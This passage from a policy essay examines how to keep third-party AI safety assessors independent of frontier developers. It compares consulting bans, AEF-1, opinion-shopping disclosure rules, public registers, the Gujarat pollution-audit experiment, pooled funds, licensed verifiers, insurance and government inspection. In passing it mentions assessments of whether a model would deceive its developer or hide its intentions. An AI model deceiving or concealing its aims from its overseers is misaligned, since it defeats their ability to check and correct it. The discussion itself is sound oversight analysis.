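A ban on consulting for the same client addresses a different source of income. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later barred auditors of listed companies from selling those companies several other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. The ban removes business that an auditor could lose by giving a harsh opinion, and it keeps auditors from judging their own work.

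Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI shows why that second purpose matters for AI. If Goodfire later gave an opinion on the monitoring it is helping OpenAI to improve, it would partly be assessing its own work. Advice during an assessment raises a milder version of the problem. METR recommended changes to OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, so if METR had later given an opinion on those tests, it would have been assessing some of its own suggestions.

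Faculty, the assessor embedded at Anthropic, is owned by Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. A ban on consulting would not necessarily cover this arrangement, which is a business partnership rather than consulting for Anthropic. American auditors face a separate rule against significant business relationships with the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI assessors would also have to cover their parent companies.

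### Job moves, rotation and signatures

An assessor who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to annoy it. A cooling-off period makes the assessor wait before taking a job there. In the United States, an audit firm loses its independence if someone from the audit team joins a listed client in a senior financial role within a year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that people who leave a developer don't immediately assess their own work or their friends'. The wait makes a quick reward for a favourable opinion less likely, but an assessor can still hope for a job after the period ends.

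Rotation limits how familiar assessors and the people they examine can become with each other. US rules require the lead partner on an audit to hand over after five years. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow extensions. A new partner at the same firm still depends on the same client's fees. Changing firms removes that dependence, but the client chooses the new firm and so gets regular opportunities to look for a more lenient one. Five or ten years would be too long for AI in any case, since METR's first review for Anthropic dates only from 2025.

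Signing an opinion ties the signer's reputation to its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues cite research by Joseph Carcello and Chan Li on UK audits, which found that results improved once the lead partner had to sign. Signatures would also show when a developer kept the same organisation but got a different lead reviewer, though not whether the developer asked for the change.

### What AEF-1 requires

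In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems, published AEF-1, a standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. People from METR, Transluce and AVERI helped write it, but that does not commit their employers to following it. SecureBio, which also helped write AEF-1, has adopted it for all its model assessments and explains how it applies each part.

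The first part concerns access and resources. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, and another without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. It reports which versions it received and says publicly if the access was not good enough. These reports show when an assessment was narrow, but they do not oblige the developer to offer a better one. SecureBio got only four days with GPT-6 Astra, for example.

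SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and it discloses which arrangement applied. Its funding may not depend on results, and no developer may have organisational or financial control over its work. If other assessors followed the same rule on control, a developer could not buy an assessor and continue to use it as an independent one. AEF-1 also requires assessors to disclose financial dependence. Readers can then take the dependence into account, though they still have to guess how much it affected a particular opinion.

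The third part covers who interprets the evidence. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports. Developers see a draft and can point out confidential business information. They could still steer the result by asking a narrow question, so readers also need the fourth part, openness about methods and results. SecureBio discloses which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, and how long it had access.

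SecureBio withholds material that could help someone cause harm or that belongs to the developer, and states whether the omissions affect its conclusions. Developers may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

That promise may be difficult to keep in SecureBio's work for Anthropic, because assessors at Anthropic's lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic could keep readers from seeing the findings without redacting anything, by withholding approval for the whole report. There is no sign that it plans to do this, but an assessor's own rules protect readers only as far as its contract with the developer allows.

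SecureBio has also added its own rules. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes a report or statement alongside the developer's, so that a system card is not the public's only source for its findings. It keeps some test questions entirely private and compares a model's results on those with its results on the rest, which could reveal that the model had trained on the rest.

### Contracts that developers cannot bargain down

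Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts because developers could no longer choose the assessor that asked for least if every respected assessor insisted on terms like these. A developer could still choose an assessor that interprets evidence generously, and an assessor outside the forum could attract work by accepting weaker terms.

A contract can also make the assessor less dependent on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues propose that agreements state when a developer may restrict or revoke access, and that independent mediators settle disputes. In the example of the $5 million relationship, suppose the contract ran for a fixed term of several years and barred the developer from ending access because of a finding. If these terms cut the added risk of losing the relationship from 30 percentage points to 10, the expected cost of an unfavourable opinion would fall from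 $1.5 million to $0.5 million. That is below the $1 million expected cost of leniency, so the assessor would no longer gain by being lenient. But the developer would regain its influence as the term ran out.

None of these rules requires a developer to commission an assessment. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, describes how the forum's members use outside assessors "where appropriate". A developer that dislikes the standard terms can decide that an outside assessment isn't appropriate in a given case.

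### American rules against opinion shopping

US securities law deals with opinion shopping partly through disclosure. Under Item 304 of Regulation S-K, a listed company that changes its auditor must say whether the old one resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed. It must also disclose any adverse, qualified or similar opinion in the old auditor's last two annual reports. The company normally has four business days to announce the change.

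The company must also describe any disagreement from roughly the past two years that, if unresolved, would have led the auditor to mention the matter in its report. A difference of opinion counts even if nobody argued about it. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, and the company must file that letter publicly. The company can therefore hide a dispute only if its former auditor also leaves it out of the letter.

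Item 304 also covers companies that sound out an auditor before hiring it. If the company had asked its new auditor how to account for a particular transaction, or what kind of opinion it might give, the company may have to disclose the issue and the new auditor's view. This rule applies if the auditor gave a written report, or oral advice that was important to the company's decision. It also covers consultations about anything the company had disputed with its former auditor.

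The rule covers only consultations with the auditor the company hired, so a company that approached four firms would not have to reveal what the other three said. If Lennox's estimate for US companies is roughly right, disclosure did not end opinion shopping, though it may have discouraged some of it.

AS 6105, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of US listed companies, sets duties for accountants who give second opinions. It applies when a company asks an outside accountant how to treat a specific transaction, or what kind of audit opinion it could expect. The accountant should ask the company's permission to consult its existing auditor, who may know of facts the company left out or may already have rejected the treatment the company wants. The accountant also may not write a report on a hypothetical transaction, because the accountant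 could not know whether an existing auditor had reached a different conclusion, and this ban makes it harder for companies to shop for opinions anonymously.

The same practice could help with safety cases. Suppose a developer with a flawed case may try two assessors, each with a 40% chance of missing the flaw. The developer then has a 64% chance of getting a favourable opinion. If hearing the first assessor's objection lowers the second's chance of missing the flaw to 10%, the developer's chance falls to 46%. A reader's confidence that a case with a favourable opinion is sound would be about 90% instead of 86%. The second assessor might also repeat a mistaken objection to a sound case, so it would do better to record its own view before hearing the first assessor's.

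Both American rules depend on each company having a continuing auditor. AI developers usually commission separate reviews, so they can stop using an assessor without dismissing it, and a new assessor may not know which earlier assessors to contact.

### Grades of independence in engineering

Engineers often adjust how independent an assessor must be to the harm a failure could cause. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant, sets these minimums for much of a system's life:

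| Possible consequence | Who may assess safety |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | An independent person |
| Serious permanent injury or one death | An independent person or department |
| Several deaths | An independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | An independent organisation |

In the middle two rows, the stricter choice suits designs that are new, complex or outside most of the company's experience. An independent person must not have been responsible for the work under assessment. An independent organisation must have separate management and resources, but a large company may be able to use a sufficiently separate part of itself.

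Frontier safety cases often concern disasters that could kill very many people, which would put them in the last row of the scale. The scale is therefore more useful for deciding who may assess less dangerous systems. It also measures an assessor's separation from the design work, which is not enough on its own. The Nimrod's independent adviser, for example, signed without reading the reports.

ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for organisations that inspect products and installations, classifies them by their ties to what they inspect. In the 2012 edition, a Type A body is a third party that does not design, make, sell, own, use or maintain the kinds of items it inspects. A Type B body is part of a larger organisation and inspects only for it, but its inspectors must be separate from the people who do such work. A Type C body may both inspect items and do this other work, for its own organisation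 or for others, if it keeps the responsibilities separate. Normally the same person may not both make and inspect an item.

Labels like these would give readers of AI assessments more information than the word "independent". Anthropic's internal review team would resemble Type B. Goodfire would be closer to Type C if it gave an opinion on systems it had helped OpenAI improve. METR's reviews of Anthropic look most like Type A. But a company can still choose and pay the Type A body that inspects it.

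### A register of every assessment

Item 304 works because outsiders already know that a listed company must have an auditor. For AI, a public register would first have to show which assessments exist. Each entry would list the developer, assessor, broad subject and start date, and later record whether the assessor completed the work, abandoned it or published an opinion.

Medicine has a similar system. In 2005, leading medical journals began to refuse reports of clinical trials unless the researchers had registered the trial before enrolling patients. A company could no longer run several trials and reveal only the successful one without leaving a record of the others. Readers of AI assessments could likewise ignore any opinion whose assessor had not registered the work in advance.

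To see what the register would add, suppose 800 of 1,000 safety cases are sound. Suppose also that assessors reject one in five sound cases and approve two in five unsound ones, that their errors are independent, and that every developer tries up to three assessors, stopping if one approves.

| What the register shows | Sound cases | Flawed cases | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first assessor approved | 640 | 80 | 89% |
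| One rejected, then one approved | 128 | 48 | 73% |
| Two rejected, then one approved | 26 | 29 | 47% |
| Three rejected | 6 | 43 | 13% |

Without the register, a reader who sees only one favourable opinion cannot tell the first three rows apart, and should be about 84% confident that the case is sound. The register would help the 640 developers whose sound cases passed on the first attempt, because readers could trust them more. It would disadvantage the 154 whose sound cases passed only on a second or third attempt. This is a reason to publish the earlier objections, so that readers can judge them.

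The register would also have to record why an assessment ended. Suppose one in five assessments ends early for unrelated reasons, such as a cancelled product. If the register listed both these and rejections as "ended without an opinion", a reader who saw one such entry followed by an approval should be about 81% confident. If the assessor recorded the reason, the reader should be 89% confident after an unrelated ending and 73% confident after a rejection. The former assessor should be able to give its own account, as under Item 304, because the developer has an obvious reason to describe a rejection as a change of plan.

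Blocked opinions would become visible too, because the register would separate developers that suppressed an unfavourable opinion from those that never hired an assessor.

Developers could still sound out assessors before any work began without this appearing in the register, unless it also covered serious enquiries. The register would also be slow to identify lenient assessors. If assessors never rejected sound cases, one that missed 70% of unsound cases would approve about 19 cases in 20, and one that missed 10% would approve about 16. The stricter assessor would still have about a 10% chance of approving 19 or more by luck, and AI assessors may take years to publish 20 comparable opinions each.

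### What a register would cost

An entry could reveal a developer's plans. If a biology specialist started work at a company in March, competitors might guess that the company would release a model with new biological abilities in the spring. Homewood and colleagues list release schedules among the commercial secrets that reviews could expose.

An entry could also show attackers whom to target. A list of small nonprofits with current access to unreleased models would be useful to a thief. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes stolen credentials and access that continues after the job ends among seven kinds of security risk from outside assessments. The danger is real, although Google supported the work and a developer has an interest in stressing these risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security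 incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

Delaying disclosure would reduce both problems. The assessor could file a dated entry with a neutral registrar, who would keep it sealed until the model is released or, if the model stays inside the company, until a fixed deadline. The developer could not remove the entry after a bad result. Brundage and colleagues accept that the exact scope of an audit may have to stay confidential, but they think readers need to know who did it, when, why and how. They also propose a public tracker that lists each company's lead auditor and recent conclusions. An oversight body that maintains this tracker could also hold the sealed entries.

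A register might discourage voluntary assessments. A developer that fears a permanent record of failure could commission fewer of them, or call them "consulting" to avoid registration. Defining assessments by the work done would make relabelling harder. The register could, for example, cover any outsider who receives nonpublic information in order to judge a model's safety. Assessors could file the entries themselves and refuse unregistered work, but their contracts would have to allow this. The excerpts OpenAI has published from its contracts make the contract terms confidential.

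### The shortage of experts

Strict rules could exclude most of the people able to do this work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the assessors as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many experts own shares in frontier developers and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

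The objection is serious, because an independent assessor who doesn't understand the subject may miss more flaws than a biased expert. In the earlier illustration, an expert who gave the developer the benefit of the doubt in five close calls approved 13 of the 20 flawed safety cases. A newcomer with no ties to the developer but a miss rate of 0.7 would approve 14, so a rule that replaced the expert with the newcomer would make the result slightly worse.

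Auditors can use the expert's knowledge without giving the expert the final decision. Suppose an independent lead reviewer checks the close calls and reverses three of the five lenient ones. The pair would then approve ten flawed cases, and a favourable opinion would justify about 89% confidence, compared with 86% for the biased expert alone. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that, where a long cooling-off period would be impractical, recent employees of a frontier developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question while someone else leads the audit. They want auditors to justify such exceptions and disclose them prominently.

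A lead reviewer might be in charge in name only, while a subcontractor makes the decisions. Brundage and colleagues cite this risk as another reason to require signatures. A signature helps only if the person signing knows enough to disagree with the subcontractor. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm with an evaluation organisation such as METR, which would combine experience of independence rules with technical skill. But an accountant who cannot follow an argument about model training may have to accept the evaluator's word on difficult judgements.

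The shortage of experts is also an objection to only some of the rules. Bans on owning shares and long cooling-off periods exclude people, and revenue caps exclude small organisations. Flat fees, signed opinions, disclosure of conflicts and a register don't exclude anyone, so the shortage is no reason to delay them.

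## Changing who appoints and pays the assessor

The rules on conflicts of interest mostly leave the developer free to choose its assessor, but several proposals would give that choice to someone else. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

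### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to file a yearly audit of their emissions. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The court that created this system included safeguards like those now proposed for AI. An audit team could audit at most 15 factories a year, an audit firm could not keep the same factory for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

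The safeguards did not work. Factories reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly $800. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors, factories and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of them in a new system and left the rest in the old one. In the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose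 readings best matched the repeat readings received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for particles in chimney smoke were over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59%. The auditors had reported 73% of the particle readings as just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

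Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors in the new system still reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

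Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of this difference, and the estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that factories responded to honest reports mostly where they expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

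The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few factories to test each one separately. The changes also probably depended on one another. A factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat readings would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired, and an auditor whose fee was too low would have to skip measurements. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonuses. When they began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old system, after falling during the first year. But the researchers introduced the bonuses throughout the new system at once, so they had no comparison group within it and something else could have caused the jump.

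Some of this would carry over to AI more easily than the rest. A second team can repeat a smoke reading within days to check whether the first was right. It could also rerun many tests of an AI model, but could not so easily check a judgement that the model would never deceive its developer. The researchers also had at least 34 audit firms to choose from in Gujarat, while AI has a handful of assessors. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as an assessor of a frontier developer certainly would. They also warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if the experiment had lasted more than two years.

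### The main proposals for AI

The proposals differ in how much control they leave the developer:

| Proposal | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund |
| Appointment by a regulator | The regulator, perhaps at random | Developers, through a levy | The regulator |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer, or the regulator by withdrawing the licence |
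| Mandatory insurance | An insurer that the developer chooses | The insurer, out of the premium | The insurer, or the developer by changing insurers |
| Government assessment | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The government |

### Pooled funds and levies

In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so the fund could pay for extensive auditing. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and select, pay and rotate the assessors.

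Capital spending is an awkward basis for the payment because some frontier developers rent much of their computing power from other companies. A developer that rented data centres would pay less than one that built them, even if their models were equally dangerous. A levy on all spending on computing power would be fairer, but developers would have to disclose that spending to the fund.

The fund would end the developer's control over fees, but its control over access would also need to end. In the earlier example of a $5 million relationship, access was worth so much that the assessor would gain by being lenient even if it did not need the developer's fees. Koivula and Tlaie recognise this problem and say assessors must have sufficient access and a protected way to report interference. They also want sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a company could avoid these by leaving a voluntary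 fund. A levy required by law, with a duty to admit the assessors the fund sends, would be harder to escape.

Assessors would instead have a reason to please the fund. If developers had much influence over it, they might agree on assessors who cause little trouble for any of them. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to maintain a list of approved evaluation methods. This would keep out careless work, but it might also lead every assessor to miss the same flaws. The fund could reduce this risk by reserving some of its money for methods not yet on the list.

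Paying assessors from a pooled fund doesn't necessarily change who chooses them. Anthropic has called for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers who shop for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. But in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the developer itself engages at least one qualified evaluator. If the fund paid whichever evaluator the developer picked, the developer could still shop for a lenient one.

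### Appointment by a regulator

A regulator could assign assessors at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. In the earlier example of three assessors with miss rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, random assignment would raise the confidence that a favourable opinion justifies from 85% back to 91%.

Developers would probably ask for a right to object to an assessor, sometimes with good reason, for example if the assessor also worked closely with a competitor. But suppose each developer could reject one of the three assessors without explanation and always rejected the strictest. The average miss rate of the other two is 0.55, so a favourable opinion would justify only 88% confidence. The regulator should therefore require a reason for each objection and check whether it is true.

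A random draw also works only if every assessor on the list can do the job. A group that specialises in biology could not replace one that studies whether models deceive their developers. The regulator could limit the draw to assessors with the right expertise, but some fields may have only one or two.

A regulator that knew which assessor was strictest could choose it, and a favourable opinion would then justify 98% confidence. But this would give the assessor a reason to please officials. A government that wants an AI company to build data centres in its country, or wants its armed forces to use the company's model, might prefer an assessor that does not cause delays. After a serious accident, the same government might reward assessors for raising objections, sound or not. Drawing the assessor at random from a list limits this influence, because officials can decide only who is on the list.

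### Licensed verifiers: Freedman and Scholl

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a market in which private regulators compete for AI companies' business. The government would set the safety outcomes and license the regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar plan for "independent verification organizations". Under the original version of that plan, participation would be voluntary, and companies that took part would receive some legal protection. Ball (2025), who was a fellow at Fathom, proposed protecting certified developers from liability when customers misuse their models.

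Fathom now thinks participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by pointing out that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. These companies do choose their auditors, however, and AI developers would typically choose their verifiers under the bill.

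Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. A verifier would establish what a model can do, and elected officials would decide how to respond. This would make it harder for a minister to change an inconvenient test result. Fathom also expects private experts to keep up with the technology better than a government could.

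Scholl quotes Freedman's argument to dispute it, doubting that the facts would be safe from political influence. Vaccines are safe, he says, yet they have become a political issue. His main objection is commercial. A developer wants a quick and cheap certificate, so verifiers would compete to do the minimum that the government allows. The rating agencies also had government certification, and any penalty for a bad rating was likely to come years after they had collected the fee. Scholl also points out that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose penalties on a developer. Under Fathom's plan, a verifier can punish a developer only by refusing certification, which risks losing a customer.

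Supporters of these plans answer that the government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. Suppose the licence in the $5 million example is worth $30 million to the assessor. If leniency has a 5% chance of being exposed, and the assessor always loses its licence when it is, the expected cost of leniency rises from $1 million to $2.5 million, more than the $1.5 million cost of an unfavourable opinion. But a government with few verifiers may hesitate to close one, as governments have with large accounting firms. If it withdrew the licence in only a quarter of the cases it discovered, the expected cost would be about $1.4 million, and the assessor would again gain by being lenient.

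The law professor Gabriel Weil raises another difficulty in his essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. To recognise a lenient verifier, the government would need much of the expertise it was trying to obtain from the market. This is only partly right, because an agency that checked one assessment in five would need equally skilled experts, but fewer of them than an agency that did every assessment itself.

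Legal protection would make the problem worse, because a lenient verifier's certificate would be more valuable if it protected the developer from lawsuits. Weil adds that the developer would then concentrate on whatever earned the protection, even if another precaution would reduce the risk more. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) says that compliance with a federal regime should not itself confer immunity. Voluntary plans need to reward companies for joining, so they have more reason to offer immunity than compulsory plans do.

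Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for verifiers, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. The Gujarat researchers partly avoided this problem by assigning auditors at random and paying the accurate ones more. A government could do the same for any AI tests that a second team can repeat. Rewarding accuracy would be much harder for judgements about rare disasters, where nobody may find out which verifier was right.

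Fathom says that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary certification better than compulsory certification, and it leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many. Fathom thereby concedes part of Scholl's point. A regulator could also assign the verifiers without undoing Freedman's separation of facts from political decisions, because the verifiers would still be outside the government.

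### Paying assessors to find faults

Whoever pays assessors has to decide what to reward. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, use game theory to show how a bounty for each fault could discourage thorough work, even though it seems a sensible way to encourage it.

In the model, each auditor chooses between thorough and cheap work. Thorough work costs one unit more and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while cheap work never does. The government cannot tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but AI companies can, and they decide how safely to work after seeing which kind they have. For some levels of risk, companies will work safely only if the auditor is thorough.

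Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company an auditor catches. A thorough auditor deters companies from cutting corners, so it finds nothing and earns no bounty. It would have been better off doing a cheaper, less thorough audit. Over time, auditors learn this and switch to cheaper audits, and companies go back to cutting corners.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor the 1.2 units in advance and taking the money back if the government later discovers unsafe work that the auditor missed. They call this a "vigilant" incentive.

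| Auditor's choice | How companies respond | Auditor's profit with a bounty | Auditor's profit with a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | They work safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Cheap | They cut corners | 0 | 0 |

Under this scheme, thorough auditors earn more because the government pays for deterrence even when there is nothing to catch. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, many auditors chose thorough work, though some returned to cheaper, less thorough work after companies had been safe for a while. The effect was weaker with only ten AI companies, which is closer to the number that build frontier models.

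The scheme also depends on the government discovering what auditors missed. It could discover fairly soon that companies were selling models they had never tested. But an auditor could miss a flaw with a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster each year and keep the money for decades. The government would need its own way to look for such flaws, and Bova et al. accept that their scheme needs strong government monitoring.

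They also warn that a reputation can work like a bounty for reporting faults. If readers ranked assessors by how many faults they reported, an assessor that made developers more careful would have fewer to report and would rank lower. It might exaggerate small problems to protect its ranking. The bonuses in Gujarat avoided this by rewarding agreement with the repeat reading, so an auditor earned as much for correctly reporting a clean factory as a dirty one.

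### Insurers as the assessor's client

Weil would replace the verifiers with insurers. The law would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, and an insurer would assess a developer's risks before setting the premium, using its own specialists or an outside assessor. The insurer would have a reason to choose a good assessor, because it might have to pay for the damage if the assessor missed a serious flaw. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester, started this way in 1894, when fire insurers wanted to know which electrical equipment was likely to cause fires in the buildings they covered.

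A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but unlike a lenient verifier, an insurer that charged too little would lose money when claims came in. This deterrent depends on courts making developers pay for the harm they cause. In comments on a draft report for California, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned that insurance probably won't work without liability.

Insurers also care about the claims they pay, which may be quite different from the harm an AI system does. An insurer could reduce its costs by excluding a risk from the policy or fighting claims in court. An employee of one AI insurance start-up raises the same concern in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, and asks whether outside verification might become a box-ticking exercise.

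CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers also face practical obstacles, because they cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether the safeguards customers claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks before, including satellites when there was no record of losses. They could base premiums on test results, the computing power used in training, and how people use a model. They could also charge more when a developer is hard to assess, so developers would save money by being more open.

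The proposal works least well for losses too large to insure. Suppose one flaw in a safety case has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and another has a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the first flaw costs the insurer an average of $10 million a year and the second only $100,000. The expected harm from the second flaw is ten times as large, but the insurer has a hundredth of the financial incentive to look for it.

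Weil accepts that insurers would have no more at stake in such disasters than a paid auditor does. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far beyond what private insurers could pay. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep some public oversight of extreme risks.

He also suggests ways to make developers bear more of the cost. All frontier developers could share the bill for a disaster that one of them causes, as the operators of American nuclear reactors do under the Price-Anderson Act. This would give each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safety, but a large enough disaster could bankrupt all of them. Courts could also award extra damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. The developer would then pay while it still had money, if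 someone discovered the near miss and could estimate how close it came to catastrophe.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity and receive regular payments from the developer, but they could lose the money if a defined disaster occurred. Because the money is set aside in advance, it would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. The bonds could cover more than ordinary insurance, though only up to the amount invested. The contract would have to define an AI catastrophe clearly enough to settle whether one had happened.

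Finally, Weil argues that precautions against insurable losses also reduce the largest risks. Better security against model theft, for example, would help with both. Insurers would be less likely to pay for a long study of whether a model hides its intentions if such models seldom cause ordinary claims. Insurers may therefore be good clients for assessments of common failures, but someone else would have to commission assessments of catastrophic risks.

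### A public inspector for the assessors

A government could let developers keep hiring their assessors but check the assessors' work. The United States did this for financial audits in 2002, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Listed companies still hire their own auditors, but the PCAOB decides who may audit them, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Compulsory fees, mainly from listed companies, fund this work, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the firms being inspected. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had also argued for compulsory rotation of auditors, which the 2002 reform did not include.

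The PCAOB's record is mixed. In about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, its staff found at least one area where the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, compared with about 40% in 2022 and 39% in 2024. The PCAOB chooses many of the audits it inspects for their risk, so these rates do not apply to all audits, and weak evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But auditors were still making serious mistakes after two decades of inspections, although investors would have known much less about those mistakes without the inspections.

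Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its senior staff had used leaked lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG and from a PCAOB employee who hoped to join. KPMG staff then reworked some of the audit files before the inspectors arrived. An inspector of AI assessors would need its own rules on job moves, and should keep secret which assessments it will check until the last moment, as the colleges in Gujarat did.

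Unlike readers, an AI inspector could see the evidence behind a redacted report, such as METR's November assessment of Anthropic, and say whether it supported the published conclusions. The inspector could also insert flaws into practice safety cases to estimate how often each assessor misses them. Even limited checks might deter leniency. If the inspector reviewed a random one in five assessments, there would be about a 67% chance that it reviewed at least one of an assessor's five lenient assessments.

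How much readers learn would depend on what the inspector can publish. The PCAOB must keep its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages firms to fix them, but investors may never learn which firms had poor controls. For AI, the same rule would hide the information that readers most need to tell a careful assessor from a lenient one. An inspector could also miss the same problems as the assessors, particularly if it checked only whether they had followed accepted methods.

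### Assessment by the government

A government could also assess frontier models itself, much as the Food and Drug Administration assesses medical devices in the United States. Developers could not choose their assessor or threaten to switch to another. Since there are few frontier developers, one well-staffed laboratory could plausibly examine them all, although it could not cover the thousands of companies that build products on their models. The laboratory could also use secret information about weapons that private assessors may not see. But it would need a legal right to enter the companies and see their records, or it would depend on developers' permission, much as METR does.

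Bova et al. compare direct government regulation with a market of private auditors under vigilant incentives. When both were equally good at catching unsafe work, the government reduced risk more because it never switched to cheaper checks. For the same reason, it also slowed companies down when the risk was low enough that society would have preferred faster progress. Bova et al. favour private auditors when the government is unsure how large the risks are, but consider government monitoring a necessary complement.

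That preference depends on how much of the harm falls on people outside the AI companies. When Bova et al. assumed that this harm was large, for example a fifth of society's benefit from getting new AI abilities early, needless delay no longer mattered much. In their model, the case for preferring private auditors is therefore weaker for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones.

The same government might also want to buy the model, or want its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign competitors. An official assessment could then be lenient for reasons unrelated to fees. Secrecy would make this harder to detect. Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected in August to the US government keeping its rules for advanced AI private. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger rules, said such a rulebook could not work if only technology companies knew its contents.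 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who was more worried about excessive regulation, feared that the government was creating an arbitrary licensing system in secret.

Freedman's argument for separating facts from political decisions is strongest here, because the same officials might both assess a model and decide whether to allow its release. A government can separate those jobs without using private verifiers. In American aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. A government could likewise require a public AI laboratory to publish its findings and give it no power over releases, though politicians would still have to approve the laboratory's budget.

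## What laws and government agreements require

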